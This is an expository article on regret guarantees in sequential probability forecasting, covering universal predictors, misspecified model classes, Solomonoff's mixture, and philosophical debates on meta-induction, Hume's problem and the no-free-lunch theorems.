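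*Sequential Probability Assignment with Contexts* extends Shtarkov's sum to compute the regret exactly. Once the adversary chooses a tree of inputs, each label sequence determines the inputs, and so the best likelihood in the class. The regret for that tree is the logarithm of the sum of these likelihoods over all label sequences, and the regret of the class is the largest over all trees. For thresholds on the midpoint tree, all $2^n$ label sequences have a best likelihood of 1, so the regret is $n$ bits. If the inputs are fixed and distinct, only $n+1$ sequences have a best likelihood of 1, and the regret is $\log_2(n+1)$, or about 10 bits for a thousand inputs.

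### Misspecified sources of labels

These results assume nothing about the labels. Vituri and Feder treat labels from a random source that may lie outside the class, with i.i.d. inputs from a known distribution. The source must be *causal*, which means that each label can depend on earlier rounds and the current input but not on later inputs. The smallest worst-case regret is then

$$\max_\pi\Big\{\sum_{t=1}^n I_\pi(P;Y_t\mid X^t,Y^{t-1})-\mathbb E_\pi\big[D(P\|\Theta)\big]\Big\},$$

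where $\pi$ is a prior on the sources. The sum is the *directed information* from the source to the labels. It measures what each label reveals about the source to someone who has seen only the inputs so far. The other term is the penalty for distance from the class, as in the problem without inputs.

If the sources are the thresholds, the penalty is zero. The directed information is the entropy of the labels given the inputs, because the threshold and the inputs determine every label. With a thousand uniform inputs, this entropy is at most $\log_2 1001$, about 10 bits, and a uniform prior on the threshold gives 9.4 bits. So the regret in the realizable setting with random inputs is almost the same as for worst-case labels on inputs known in advance.

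For noncausal sources, Vituri and Feder prove only a lower bound. It replaces the directed information with the mutual information between the source and the labels given all the inputs, including later ones that an online forecaster has not yet seen. The bound is exact if the sources and the models treat each round separately, because later inputs then carry no information about the current label. The theory does not cover the midpoint adversary, because its inputs depend on earlier labels. Vituri and Feder describe the online problem with inputs as "largely unresolved" even when the source belongs to the model class.

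## Can the model class be made large enough to contain the truth?

A forecaster who suspects that every model in the class is wrong can add models until the class contains the source. Under log-loss, this adds little loss on data that the old models predicted well, because the new models can share a small prior weight. But for the largest classes, no useful regret bound holds for all the new models at once.

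### All stationary sources

The stationary ergodic sources mentioned earlier include coins, Markov chains and many sources with unlimited memory. They also include a source that repeats a fixed block of 1,000 tosses forever, starting at a random point in the block. If an opponent chooses the block by tossing a fair coin, the first 1,000 outcomes look like fair tosses to any forecaster, who loses at least 1,000 bits on average. Someone who knows the block loses at most ten bits, because they have to learn only the starting point. The same argument with a block of length $n$ shows that $C_n$ for this class is at least $n-\log_2 n$. At $n=1000$ this is about 990 bits, almost as much as the 1,000 bits lost by forecasting 1/2 every time.

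Each of these sources becomes easy to predict once its block repeats. The regret per toss can tend to zero for each stationary source separately, as Boris Ryabko proved in 1988 with a mixture of Markov predictors of every memory length. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Daniil Ryabko, 2020) gives a short proof for a mixture of countably many Markov models.

Let $h_k$ be the expected loss per toss of someone who knows the source's probabilities given the last $k$ outcomes. As $k$ grows, $h_k$ falls to a limit $h$, the long-run loss of someone who knows the source completely. With the earlier mixture over memory lengths, the regret per toss is at most about

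$$(h_k-h)+\frac{2^k}{n}\Big(\frac12\log_2\frac n{2^k}+1\Big).$$

The first term is the loss from forgetting everything older than $k$ tosses, and the second is the loss from having to learn $2^k$ probabilities. The bound holds for every $k$ at once, so the forecaster is guaranteed its smallest value over $k$, and the best $k$ depends on the source. If $h_k-h=2^{-k}$, the bound at a million tosses is smallest at $k=9$, where it is 0.005 bits per toss. If $h_k-h=1/k$ instead, it is smallest at $k=11$, where it is 0.10 bits per toss. A million times as much data lowers that only to 0.04 bits per toss.

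The gap can close arbitrarily slowly. Shields (1993), in *Universal redundancy rates do not exist*, proved that for any forecasting method and any function that grows more slowly than $n$, the regret on some ergodic source exceeds that function at infinitely many lengths. One such function is $n/\log_2 n$, which is about 50,000 bits at a million tosses. Shields's sources had zero entropy, so someone who knew them could eventually predict almost perfectly. Shields and Weiss (1994), in *Universal redundancy rates for B-processes do not exist*, found equally bad sources that are almost as random as fair coins. These are all B-processes, which can be built by applying a fixed rule to a stream of independent random numbers.

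The convergence also holds only on average over time. *Weakly Convergent Nonparametric Forecasting of Stationary Time Series* (2008) reports that Bailey and Boris Ryabko each proved that no method's individual forecasts converge for every stationary ergodic source. A source of the kind Ryabko used moves up a ladder one rung at a time with probability 2/3 and otherwise falls to the bottom. It prints a marker at the bottom and a fixed but unknown 0 or 1 on every other rung. Whenever it reaches a rung for the first time, the forecaster has no way to know the symbol there. The source reaches only about thirty new rungs in the first million steps, so their effect on the average error vanishes, but it never stops reaching new ones.

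With infinitely many possible outcomes, even this weak guarantee can fail. According to *Coding on countably infinite alphabets* (2008), no predictor achieves regret per outcome that goes to zero for every i.i.d. source on the positive integers.

The prior weights matter too. In an example from Ryabko's book, model $k$ outputs $k$ zeros and then only ones, and the data are all zeros. Every model eventually fails, but model $k$ fits the first $k$ symbols. On a thousand zeros, the mixture loses 11 bits with weights proportional to $1/k^2$ and 999 bits with weights $2^{-k}$.

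### All computable sources

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all sources whose probabilities a program can compute. There are only countably many programs, so each source can have a positive weight. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* (Hutter, 2002) gives a source $P$ the weight $2^{-K(P)}$, where $K(P)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The mixture bound limits the total regret to $K(P)$ bits, however long the sequence. $K(P)$ depends on the programming language, but changing the language adds at most the length of a program that translates between the two.

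Hutter also bounds the number of wrong guesses. Suppose someone who knows the source makes $E$ errors on average, and write $S=K(P)\ln 2$ for the regret bound in nats. With two possible outcomes, the mixture makes extra errors only in rounds where its guess differs from the informed one. If the better guess is right with probability $\frac12+\frac\delta2$ in such a round, the mixture errs with a probability higher by $\delta$, and its forecast is off by at least $\delta/2$. By Pinsker's inequality the round adds at least $\delta^2/2$ nats to the total divergence, so the expected sum of $\delta^2$ is at most $2S$. The two error probabilities add up to 1 in these rounds, so if the mixture makes $\Delta$ extra errors in total, there are at most $2E+\Delta$ such rounds on average. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\Delta^2\le 2S(2E+\Delta)$, and therefore

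$$\Delta\ \le\ S+\sqrt{S^2+4ES}.$$

For a source with a 100-bit program, the mixture makes at most 139 errors if the source is perfectly predictable. If a forecaster that knows the source makes 100,000 errors, the mixture makes at most 5,335 more.

No program can compute this predictor's forecasts. If one could, a slightly longer program could print, at every step, an outcome to which the mixture gives probability at most 1/2. That sequence would be computable, so the source that prints it would have positive weight, and the mixture's total loss on it would stay below a constant. But the mixture would lose at least one bit at every step, which is a contradiction. A world that contains such a predictor, and whose events depend on its forecasts, therefore need not belong to the class.

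Solomonoff's own version uses a slightly larger class. A program need only approximate each member's probabilities from below, and those probabilities may add up to less than 1. The mixture belongs to this class, but it falls outside once rescaled to add up to 1. If a program could approximate the rescaled probabilities from below, it could also bound each one from above by subtracting the lower bounds on the others from 1. The forecasts would then be computable, which they are not.

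Ryabko notes in his book that predicting all computable sources is the ultimate goal only for someone who believes that every probability in the world is computable. If the source isn't computable, the bound of $K(P)$ bits no longer applies, but the individual-sequence guarantee still holds. On any sequence, the mixture loses at most $K(Q)$ bits more than any computable predictor $Q$. The mixture therefore still predicts well when no program can compute a coin's bias. If the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule takes 100 bits to write down, the mixture's regret against the best fixed bias is at most 111 bits over a million tosses. This bound is often smaller than $K(P)$ for computable coins too. When the bias takes 1,000 bits to describe, the constant bound of 1,000 becomes the smaller one only after about $2^{1798}$ tosses.

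The mixture of Markov predictors is also computable, so Solomonoff's regret per outcome tends to zero on every stationary source. The regret per outcome does not tend to zero on the sequence in which each outcome is the one Solomonoff's mixture considers less likely. The mixture loses at least one bit per outcome on this sequence, so by the same guarantee no computable predictor can beat forecasting 1/2 on it by more than a constant number of bits.

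A narrower class allows a predictor that a computer can run. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) studies a predictor by Dębowski and Steifer whose error rate is as low as possible on computable stationary ergodic sources. It proves that the predictor is primitive recursive, meaning that a program can compute it using only loops whose number of iterations is fixed before they start.

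### If some predictor works, does a mixture work?

Stationary and computable sources come with a convenient list of models to mix, but an arbitrary class may have no such list, or even a natural way to put a prior on it. Ryabko (2009), in *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes*, proved that in the realizable setting, if some predictor's regret per outcome tends to zero on every source in a class, then some mixture of countably many members of the class has the same property. The theorem assumes only that the outcomes come from a finite alphabet.

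The proof turns the predictor $Q$ into a list of models. Fix a length $n$. Because $Q$ predicts every source $P$ in the class well, $P(y^n)$ rarely exceeds $2^{\varepsilon n}Q(y^n)$ for a small $\varepsilon$, and $P(y^n)$ is rarely below $Q(y^n)/n$. Say that $P$ covers the sequences that satisfy both conditions. Pick the source whose covered sequences have the largest total probability under $Q$, then repeatedly pick the source that adds the most probability from sequences not yet covered. The added probabilities never increase and sum to at most 1, so the $l$-th is at most $1/l$. After $l$ picks, the sequences that any source covers but the picked sources don't have total probability at most $1/l$ under $Q$, and so at most $2^{\varepsilon n}/l$ under that source. About $n2^{\varepsilon n}$ picks reduce the second bound to $1/n$. A mixture can give each picked source a weight of roughly $2^{-\varepsilon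 n}$, and its loss on covered sequences then exceeds $Q$'s by about $\varepsilon n$ bits plus a logarithmic term. Mixing these lists over all $n$ gives a single predictor that works for every length.

*Finite-time optimality of Bayesian predictors* (2018) quantifies this result. For any class and any rival predictor, some mixture over the class has a loss after $n$ outcomes that is at most about $8\log_2 n$ bits greater than the rival's, on every source in the class. That is about 80 bits after a thousand outcomes and 160 after a million.

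No constant can replace the logarithm. Ryabko's book shows this with the sequences that are all 0s from some point on. The rival always forecasts 1/2 and loses $n$ bits over the first $n$ outcomes. Any mixture must place nearly all its weight on sequences whose last 1 comes early. For large $n$, the little weight that remains is spread over $2^n$ sequences whose last 1 comes later. On some of these, the mixture does worse than the rival by an amount that grows without limit.

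### Good sources, useless experts

Now suppose the source can be anything and the class serves only as the comparator. In *Things Bayes can't do*, Ryabko (2016) constructed a class for which some predictor's regret per outcome tends to zero, but every mixture over the class, with any prior, has regret proportional to $n$.

The outcomes are 0, 1 and 2, and a coin gives 1 with probability 1/3 and 0 otherwise. For each sequence $x$ that is typical of the coin, the class contains one model. This model uses the coin's probabilities as long as the data follow $x$, and after the first deviation it predicts 2 with certainty forever.

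On the data $x$ itself, the model for $x$ loses 0.918 bits per outcome, the entropy of the coin. Forecasting with the coin does equally well on all these sequences. But a mixture gives the first $n$ outcomes of $x$ a probability equal to the coin's probability times the prior weight of the models that agree with $x$ on those outcomes. There are about $2^{0.918n}$ typical beginnings, so even with the best prior that weight is about $2^{-0.918n}$ on average. The mixture therefore loses 1.84 bits per outcome, twice as much as the coin, while giving all three outcomes probability 1/3 loses only 1.58. This can happen only if the class is uncountable, because the mixture bound rules it out for any countable class. Ryabko argues that algorithms for expert advice and minimum description length would fail in the same way, because all of them penalize models whose likelihood is already too small.

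In the same year, Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, proved a seemingly opposite result. Let $V$ be the smallest worst-case regret per outcome that any predictor can reach in the long run when the source is in the class. Some mixture of countably many members of the class always attains $V$, even if $V$ is above zero.

The theorems concern different data. The min-max theorem assumes that a member of the class generates the data, and measures regret against that source. In the counterexample, each model generates data that follow its sequence $x$ for a few outcomes and then outputs 2 forever, so a countable mixture predicts all of these sources with vanishing regret per outcome, and $V=0$. The data on which every mixture fails are sequences that follow $x$ forever, and these have probability zero under every member of the class. If we add them to the class as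 sources, $V$ rises to 0.918 bits, and by the min-max theorem some mixture over the larger class attains this value.

Ryabko concludes that a forecaster should take a class large enough to contain the source, even if the best achievable regret $V$ is then above zero, because a smaller class may be useless. One of his examples is a coin whose bias can change at arbitrary moments, on at most a fraction $\alpha$ of tosses. He puts $V$ for this coin at $\alpha(1-\frac12\log_2\alpha)$, or 0.04 bits per toss for $\alpha=0.01$. This includes the regret from relearning the bias after each change but omits the regret from not knowing when the changes occur. If the coin switches between always heads and always tails, the omitted regret alone is 0.08 bits per toss.

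The advice helps little when the class contains every source. $V$ is then one bit per toss, and always forecasting 1/2 attains it. The theorem also shows that for every predictor, some mixture does as well in the long run on each source in the class. But the proof builds the mixture from the predictor, so a forecaster who could carry out this construction could use the predictor directly.

A class large enough that we can safely assume it contains the source of the data may be too large to use as a comparator. For any sequence $x$, Ryabko's book gives a stationary source that predicts it almost perfectly. The source is another ladder, which prints the $j$-th symbol of $x$ on rung $j$ and climbs to the next rung with probability $j^2/(j+1)^2$. The chance of starting at the bottom and climbing through $n$ rungs is about $0.61/n^2$, so this model loses under 21 bits on the first thousand outcomes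 of $x$. Every strategy loses at least 1,000 bits on some sequence of that length, so none can compete with all stationary models on arbitrary data. Markov models of every finite order are a safe comparator class, since Ryabko had shown that a mixture over them matches each one's loss per outcome on any source.

### Players who predict each other

A prior that gives positive weight to the true source has a *grain of truth*. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced the condition in 1993 for players in a repeated game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them by Bayes' rule and plays a best reply. If the beliefs contain a grain of truth, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their own play approaches that of a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by deviating alone. If a player gives the opponents' actual strategies a weight of 1/1000,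 the mixture bound limits the player's total excess loss to ten bits over the infinite game.

The forecasts converge to the true probabilities for all future events together, including those in the distant future. Ryabko calls this prediction in total variation. By a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins, with a converse that Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1994, it happens exactly when the forecaster gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the truth. A grain of truth ensures this condition, but Laplace's rule does not meet it even for a coin. If the bias is 0.3, the long-run frequency of heads is 0.3 with probability 1, but a uniform prior over all biases gives that event probability zero. Laplace's forecasts for the next toss still converge to 0.3. In total variation, a predictor's error always tends to 0 or 1, and Ryabko shows that the realizable and agnostic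 problems coincide under this criterion.

It is hard to find beliefs that satisfy the condition for both players. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. Suppose each expects the other to toss a coin of fixed unknown bias. The best reply is then to choose heads or tails according to which side the opponent has shown more often. Both players follow a deterministic rule, and neither behaves like the coin the other is trying to learn. Widening the beliefs to all computable strategies doesn't solve the problem, because the best reply to a mixture over these need not be computable. John Nachbar proved in 1997 that a similar conflict arises in many repeated games. If beliefs are rich enough in a certain sense, the best replies to them fall outside what the beliefs allow for.

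In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein constructed a class that does contain the best replies to its own mixtures. Its members may consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. No program can compute the oracle, which answers at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction.

### Sets of distributions instead of single models

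Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *infra-Bayesianism* drops the requirement that some model describe the source completely. A hypothesis becomes a set of distributions, and the agent judges each choice by its expected result under the worst member of the set. The truth only has to lie somewhere in the set, so a hypothesis can say, for example, that every second toss lands heads and leave the others open. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) works with *credal sets*, which are closed and convex, such as all probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7 that a ball drawn from an urn is red. The guarantee is weaker in return. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) explains that such a learner competes with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, which is easier than competing with the best choice in hindsight. If the set is wide, that value may be very low. Worst-case rules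 are older than infra-Bayesianism, and Bayesian critics also object that they can lead to inconsistent choices. With the urn above, an agent would refuse to pay 40 for a bet that returns 100 on red, and would refuse the same bet on any other colour, although the two bets together cost 80 and return 100 for certain. An agent that plans both purchases together avoids this, but it has to keep to the plan after learning something new. Infra-Bayesianism handles this by adding to each distribution an offset for the results in situations that did not arise. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) identifies this offset as the difference from ordinary credal sets.

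## Does a guarantee without assumptions justify induction?

In the eighteenth century David Hume argued that nothing justifies induction, the practice of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. Logic can't justify it, because a pattern could break tomorrow without contradiction. Past success can't either, because the step from "it has worked" to "it will work" is itself an induction. The same circular reasoning would also support the opposite practice, since someone who always expects patterns to break has usually been wrong, and by their own rule should expect to be right from now on.

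Regret bounds for individual sequences hold for every sequence of outcomes, and they can be proved without inductive inference. In *Hume's problem solved*, the philosopher Gerhard Schurz (2019) uses them to justify induction without circular reasoning.

### Schurz's argument

In the 1930s Hans Reichenbach defended induction as the best available bet rather than as a reliable method. If the frequency of an event has a limit, someone who keeps estimating it by the frequency so far will find it, and if there is no limit, nobody can find one. Sterkenburg, in *The Meta-Inductive Justification of Induction*, repeats the standard objection that a clairvoyant, for example, could perfectly predict events that have no limiting frequency. Reichenbach replied that inductive reasoners would notice the clairvoyant's success, but he never turned this reply into a proof.

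Schurz applies induction to prediction methods instead of events. A *meta-inductivist* records how well each accessible method has predicted and forecasts with a weighted average of their forecasts, giving more weight to the more successful methods, as in the Hedge algorithm. With ten methods, the meta-inductivist's average loss per round exceeds the best method's by at most 0.048 after a thousand rounds and 0.0015 after a million. This holds on every sequence if losses are between 0 and 1 and convex, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never greater than the average loss of the individual forecasts. If one of the methods is clairvoyant, the meta-inductivist soon predicts almost as well. If every method fails, so does the meta-inductivist, but nobody using those methods could have done much better.

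The rest of the argument is empirical. Science has so far predicted much better than horoscopes and oracles, so a meta-inductivist now gives it most of the weight. The mathematics justifies following the meta-inductivist, and this justifies following science. The appeal to past success is no longer circular, because a theorem rather than an induction supports giving weight to success.

To justify induction, the theorem has to hold for short sequences as well as in the limit. Sterkenburg notes that infinitely many strategies are optimal in the long run, including one that guesses arbitrarily for a million days and then copies the meta-inductivist. If long-run optimality were enough, it would justify any forecast for tomorrow.

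He also argues that the bound should treat all histories alike, because accepting a weaker general bound to get a stronger one on regular data would favor regular worlds. The adaptive algorithms described earlier largely avoid this trade-off. Ortner, who works on machine learning, considers such algorithms important for meta-induction.

A meta-inductivist who has to answer yes or no can't average forecasts. Randomizing helps only if the events don't depend on the random draw, and Schurz doesn't want to assume that. He proposes a group of meta-inductivists who divide their answers in proportion to the weights. If "yes" has 70 percent of the weight, seven out of ten members answer yes, and the bound applies to the group's average, apart from rounding. Sterkenburg finds it simpler to let one meta-inductivist state probabilities.

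### Which methods belong in the pool?

The guarantee covers only the methods that the meta-inductivist tracks. Eckhart Arnold objected in 2010 that no strategy is optimal for infinite pools in general. Sterkenburg replies that people have proposed only finitely many alternatives to science. But they keep proposing new ones, and Sterkenburg (2019) argues in a follow-up that Schurz therefore needs a notion of optimality that can handle an expanding pool.

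Schurz's theorem covers pools of methods that grow more slowly than exponentially. With $N$ methods, the bound on regret per round after $n$ rounds is about $\sqrt{\ln N/n}$. If the pool contains $n^2$ methods after $n$ rounds, the bound is 0.005 at a million rounds. If the pool doubles every round, the bound stays at 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing.

Inventing that many methods is easy. For example, one rival to science agrees with it up to today and predicts the opposite from tomorrow on. Nelson Goodman used examples of this kind to show that the same observations fit incompatible patterns. The rival has the same record as science, so it gets the same weight. If the pool contains every such rival, the meta-inductivist's forecast for tomorrow is 1/2.

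Schurz answers that his empirical claim concerns methods people have actually used, and nobody has used these. He also shows that a forecaster who tracks only a few basic methods can compete with every way of switching between them, as long as the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds. With ten basic methods and a thousand rounds, allowing three switches raises the regret bound from 0.048 to 0.17 per round. The choice of basic methods then matters a great deal, because someone could treat "science until tomorrow, then the opposite" as basic and ordinary science as the method that switches. Their regret bound would be just as valid, but they would forecast the opposite for tomorrow.

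### From the meta-inductivist to science

Suppose ten methods have answered yes-or-no questions for a thousand rounds, and science has made ten fewer errors than each of its nine rivals. If the meta-inductivist weights the methods using Hedge, with the fixed learning rate for a thousand rounds, science gets only 30 percent of the weight. If all nine rivals disagree with science about the next question, the meta-inductivist sides with them. If science had made 50 fewer errors than each rival, it would have 99 percent of the weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the argument works only if science has won by a wide margin, and he leaves open whether it has.

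Even a wide margin justifies following science only for now. Suppose science leads by 100 errors, and from the next round on it is always wrong while one rival is always right. The meta-inductivist will make about a hundred errors before switching to the rival. This doesn't violate the regret bound, which compares totals since the first round. The justification does last for some time, because at the same learning rate science keeps at least 99 percent of the weight for the next 50 rounds, whatever happens. Sterkenburg still considers this temporary justification an important result, and possibly the closest we can get to justifying induction. In *Meta-inductive Justification of Inductive Generalizations*, Schurz (2024) responds with a form of meta-induction that is meant to justify general claims as well as the next few predictions.

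Other critics doubt that the justification carries over from the meta-inductivist to science at all. Henderson (2023), in *Crossing Levels*, accepts that Schurz's argument has two steps but disputes the step to science. *Identification and Indetermination in the Meta-Inductive Approach to Induction* grants the mathematics for the sake of argument but still finds two serious obstacles.

The bounds also don't favour any particular inductive rule. Sterkenburg identifies induction with scientific method as a whole, so that the argument needs no exact definition of it. But then a scientist can't use the argument to choose between Laplace's rule and the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, except by comparing their records. The argument also doesn't explain why induction has worked so well. Igor Douven has offered an explanation based on computer simulations of how inductive practices develop in a society.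 In *On Explaining the Success of Induction*, Sterkenburg (2021) objects that induction already works in the simulated environment.

### Equal on average, different in the worst case

David Wolpert's *no-free-lunch theorems* from the 1990s seem to contradict the regret bounds, because they imply that every method makes the same number of errors on average over all possible data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with three yes-or-no predictions. Every deterministic rule makes no errors on one of the eight possible histories, one error on three, two errors on three, and three errors on the last.

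The theorems and the bounds are compatible because regret compares a forecaster with a limited class. Take three coin tosses and a class with two members, "always heads" and "always tails". A hedging rule can guess the first toss at random and repeat the first result on the second toss with probability 3/4. On the third toss, it repeats a result that has come up twice and otherwise guesses at random. The expected errors are:

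| Sequence | Better member of the class | Always heads | Random guesses | Hedging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| TTT | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Two heads, one tail (3 sequences) | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| One head, two tails (3 sequences) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Average over all 8 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Largest regret | | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

All three forecasters average 1.5 errors, as the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The better member of the class for each sequence averages 0.75, so every forecaster has an average regret of 0.75. Forecasters differ only in how their regret is distributed over the sequences. The hedging rule has a regret of 0.75 on every sequence, and no rule can have a smaller maximum regret, because a maximum is never below the average. The theorem therefore helps to prove that the hedging rule minimizes worst-case regret. For a thousand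 tosses, the smallest worst-case regret against the same class is about 12.6 errors, while always guessing heads can lead to a regret of 1,000.

Under log-loss, the methods have different average losses. Always forecasting 1/2 loses 3 bits on each of the eight sequences, the lowest possible average. Laplace's rule averages 3.19 bits, but its largest regret against the best coin is 2 bits, compared with 3 for the constant forecast.

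Averaging uniformly over sequences is equivalent to assuming that a fair coin produced the data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert hasn't justified the assumption. Other priors could equally be called uniform. After nine heads, the probability of another head is 1/2 if every sequence has the same weight, but 10/11 (Laplace's rule) if every coin bias has the same weight.

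### Guarantees relative to a model

The conflict looks sharper in classification. One learner picks the hypothesis with the fewest training errors, and another picks the one with the most. Under Wolpert's uniform prior, both have an expected error of 1/2 on inputs outside the training set. But with 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, learning theory guarantees that the first learner's expected error is within 0.019 of the best hypothesis's, and the second's is within 0.019 of the worst's.

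Wolpert pointed out that the two results measure error differently, since learning theory also counts inputs from the training set. Sterkenburg and Grünwald show that this can't be the whole explanation. With 40 yes-or-no features, uniformly distributed inputs and fewer than a million examples, the two measures differ by less than about one in a million. They explain that under the uniform prior, even the best and worst hypotheses in the class have expected errors within about 0.019 of 1/2. Both guarantees therefore hold, but even the best hypothesis is expected to do little better than guessing.

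*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) extends the theorems to scientists who choose between learning algorithms. A scientist with a fixed set of algorithms and a fixed way of choosing is another learning algorithm, so the theorems give no a priori reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to another's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply with a guarantee for *forward validation*, which trains every algorithm on half the data and keeps the one that does best on the other half. With 100 algorithms and 10,000 examples, its expected error is at most 0.021 above that of the best algorithm trained on half the data. Keeping the algorithm that does worst has no comparable guarantee, and its error approaches that of the worst algorithm in the set.

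Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model class. The assumptions are in the model class, and the algorithm is justified because it does nearly as well as possible relative to whatever class the user supplies. The no-free-lunch results do show that no algorithm that takes only data is universal, because for each one there is a situation where it fails and another algorithm succeeds.

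Hilary Putnam proved a version of this for computable predictors in 1963, using the same kind of sequence that shows Solomonoff's mixture is uncomputable. Therefore, no computable meta-inductivist can be optimal for the pool of all computable methods. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) still presents Solomonoff's mixture as evidence that general learning is possible if the world has some unspecified structure. The mixture's regret bounds support this for computable structure, but they don't show that a usable method exists.

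A guarantee relative to a class leaves open why anyone should trust the class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that justifying the class relies on earlier inferences, which have their own assumptions, and that this eventually leads back to Hume's problem. They also note that in deep learning the class and the algorithm are hard to separate. A large neural network can represent almost any function, so its architecture is a poor guide to what it will learn. Much of the inductive bias seems to come from the training procedure, which tends to find simple solutions.

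### What the three settings say about the next outcome

Suppose 800 of the first 1,000 tosses of a coin were heads. Someone who believes the coin has a fixed bias can conclude that the bias is probably within 0.025 of 0.8, and that their forecasts will approach the true probability.

In the misspecified setting with i.i.d. data, the forecaster doesn't need to believe that any model is true. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe the weaker assumption as the belief that some hypothesis in the class predicts well enough to be useful. The forecaster may conclude that their expected loss on future outcomes will be close to that of the best model in the class. This conclusion depends on assuming that the same source will produce future outcomes, a form of Hume's uniformity of nature. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this assumption is also why it is better to choose the hypothesis with the fewest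 past errors than the one with the most.

With no assumption about the data, the 800 heads in the first 1,000 tosses give no information about toss 1,001. If the next thousand tosses are all tails, Laplace's rule loses about 1,220 bits on them, more than the 1,000 bits lost by always forecasting 1/2. But its regret against the best fixed coin over all 2,000 tosses is only 5.2 bits.
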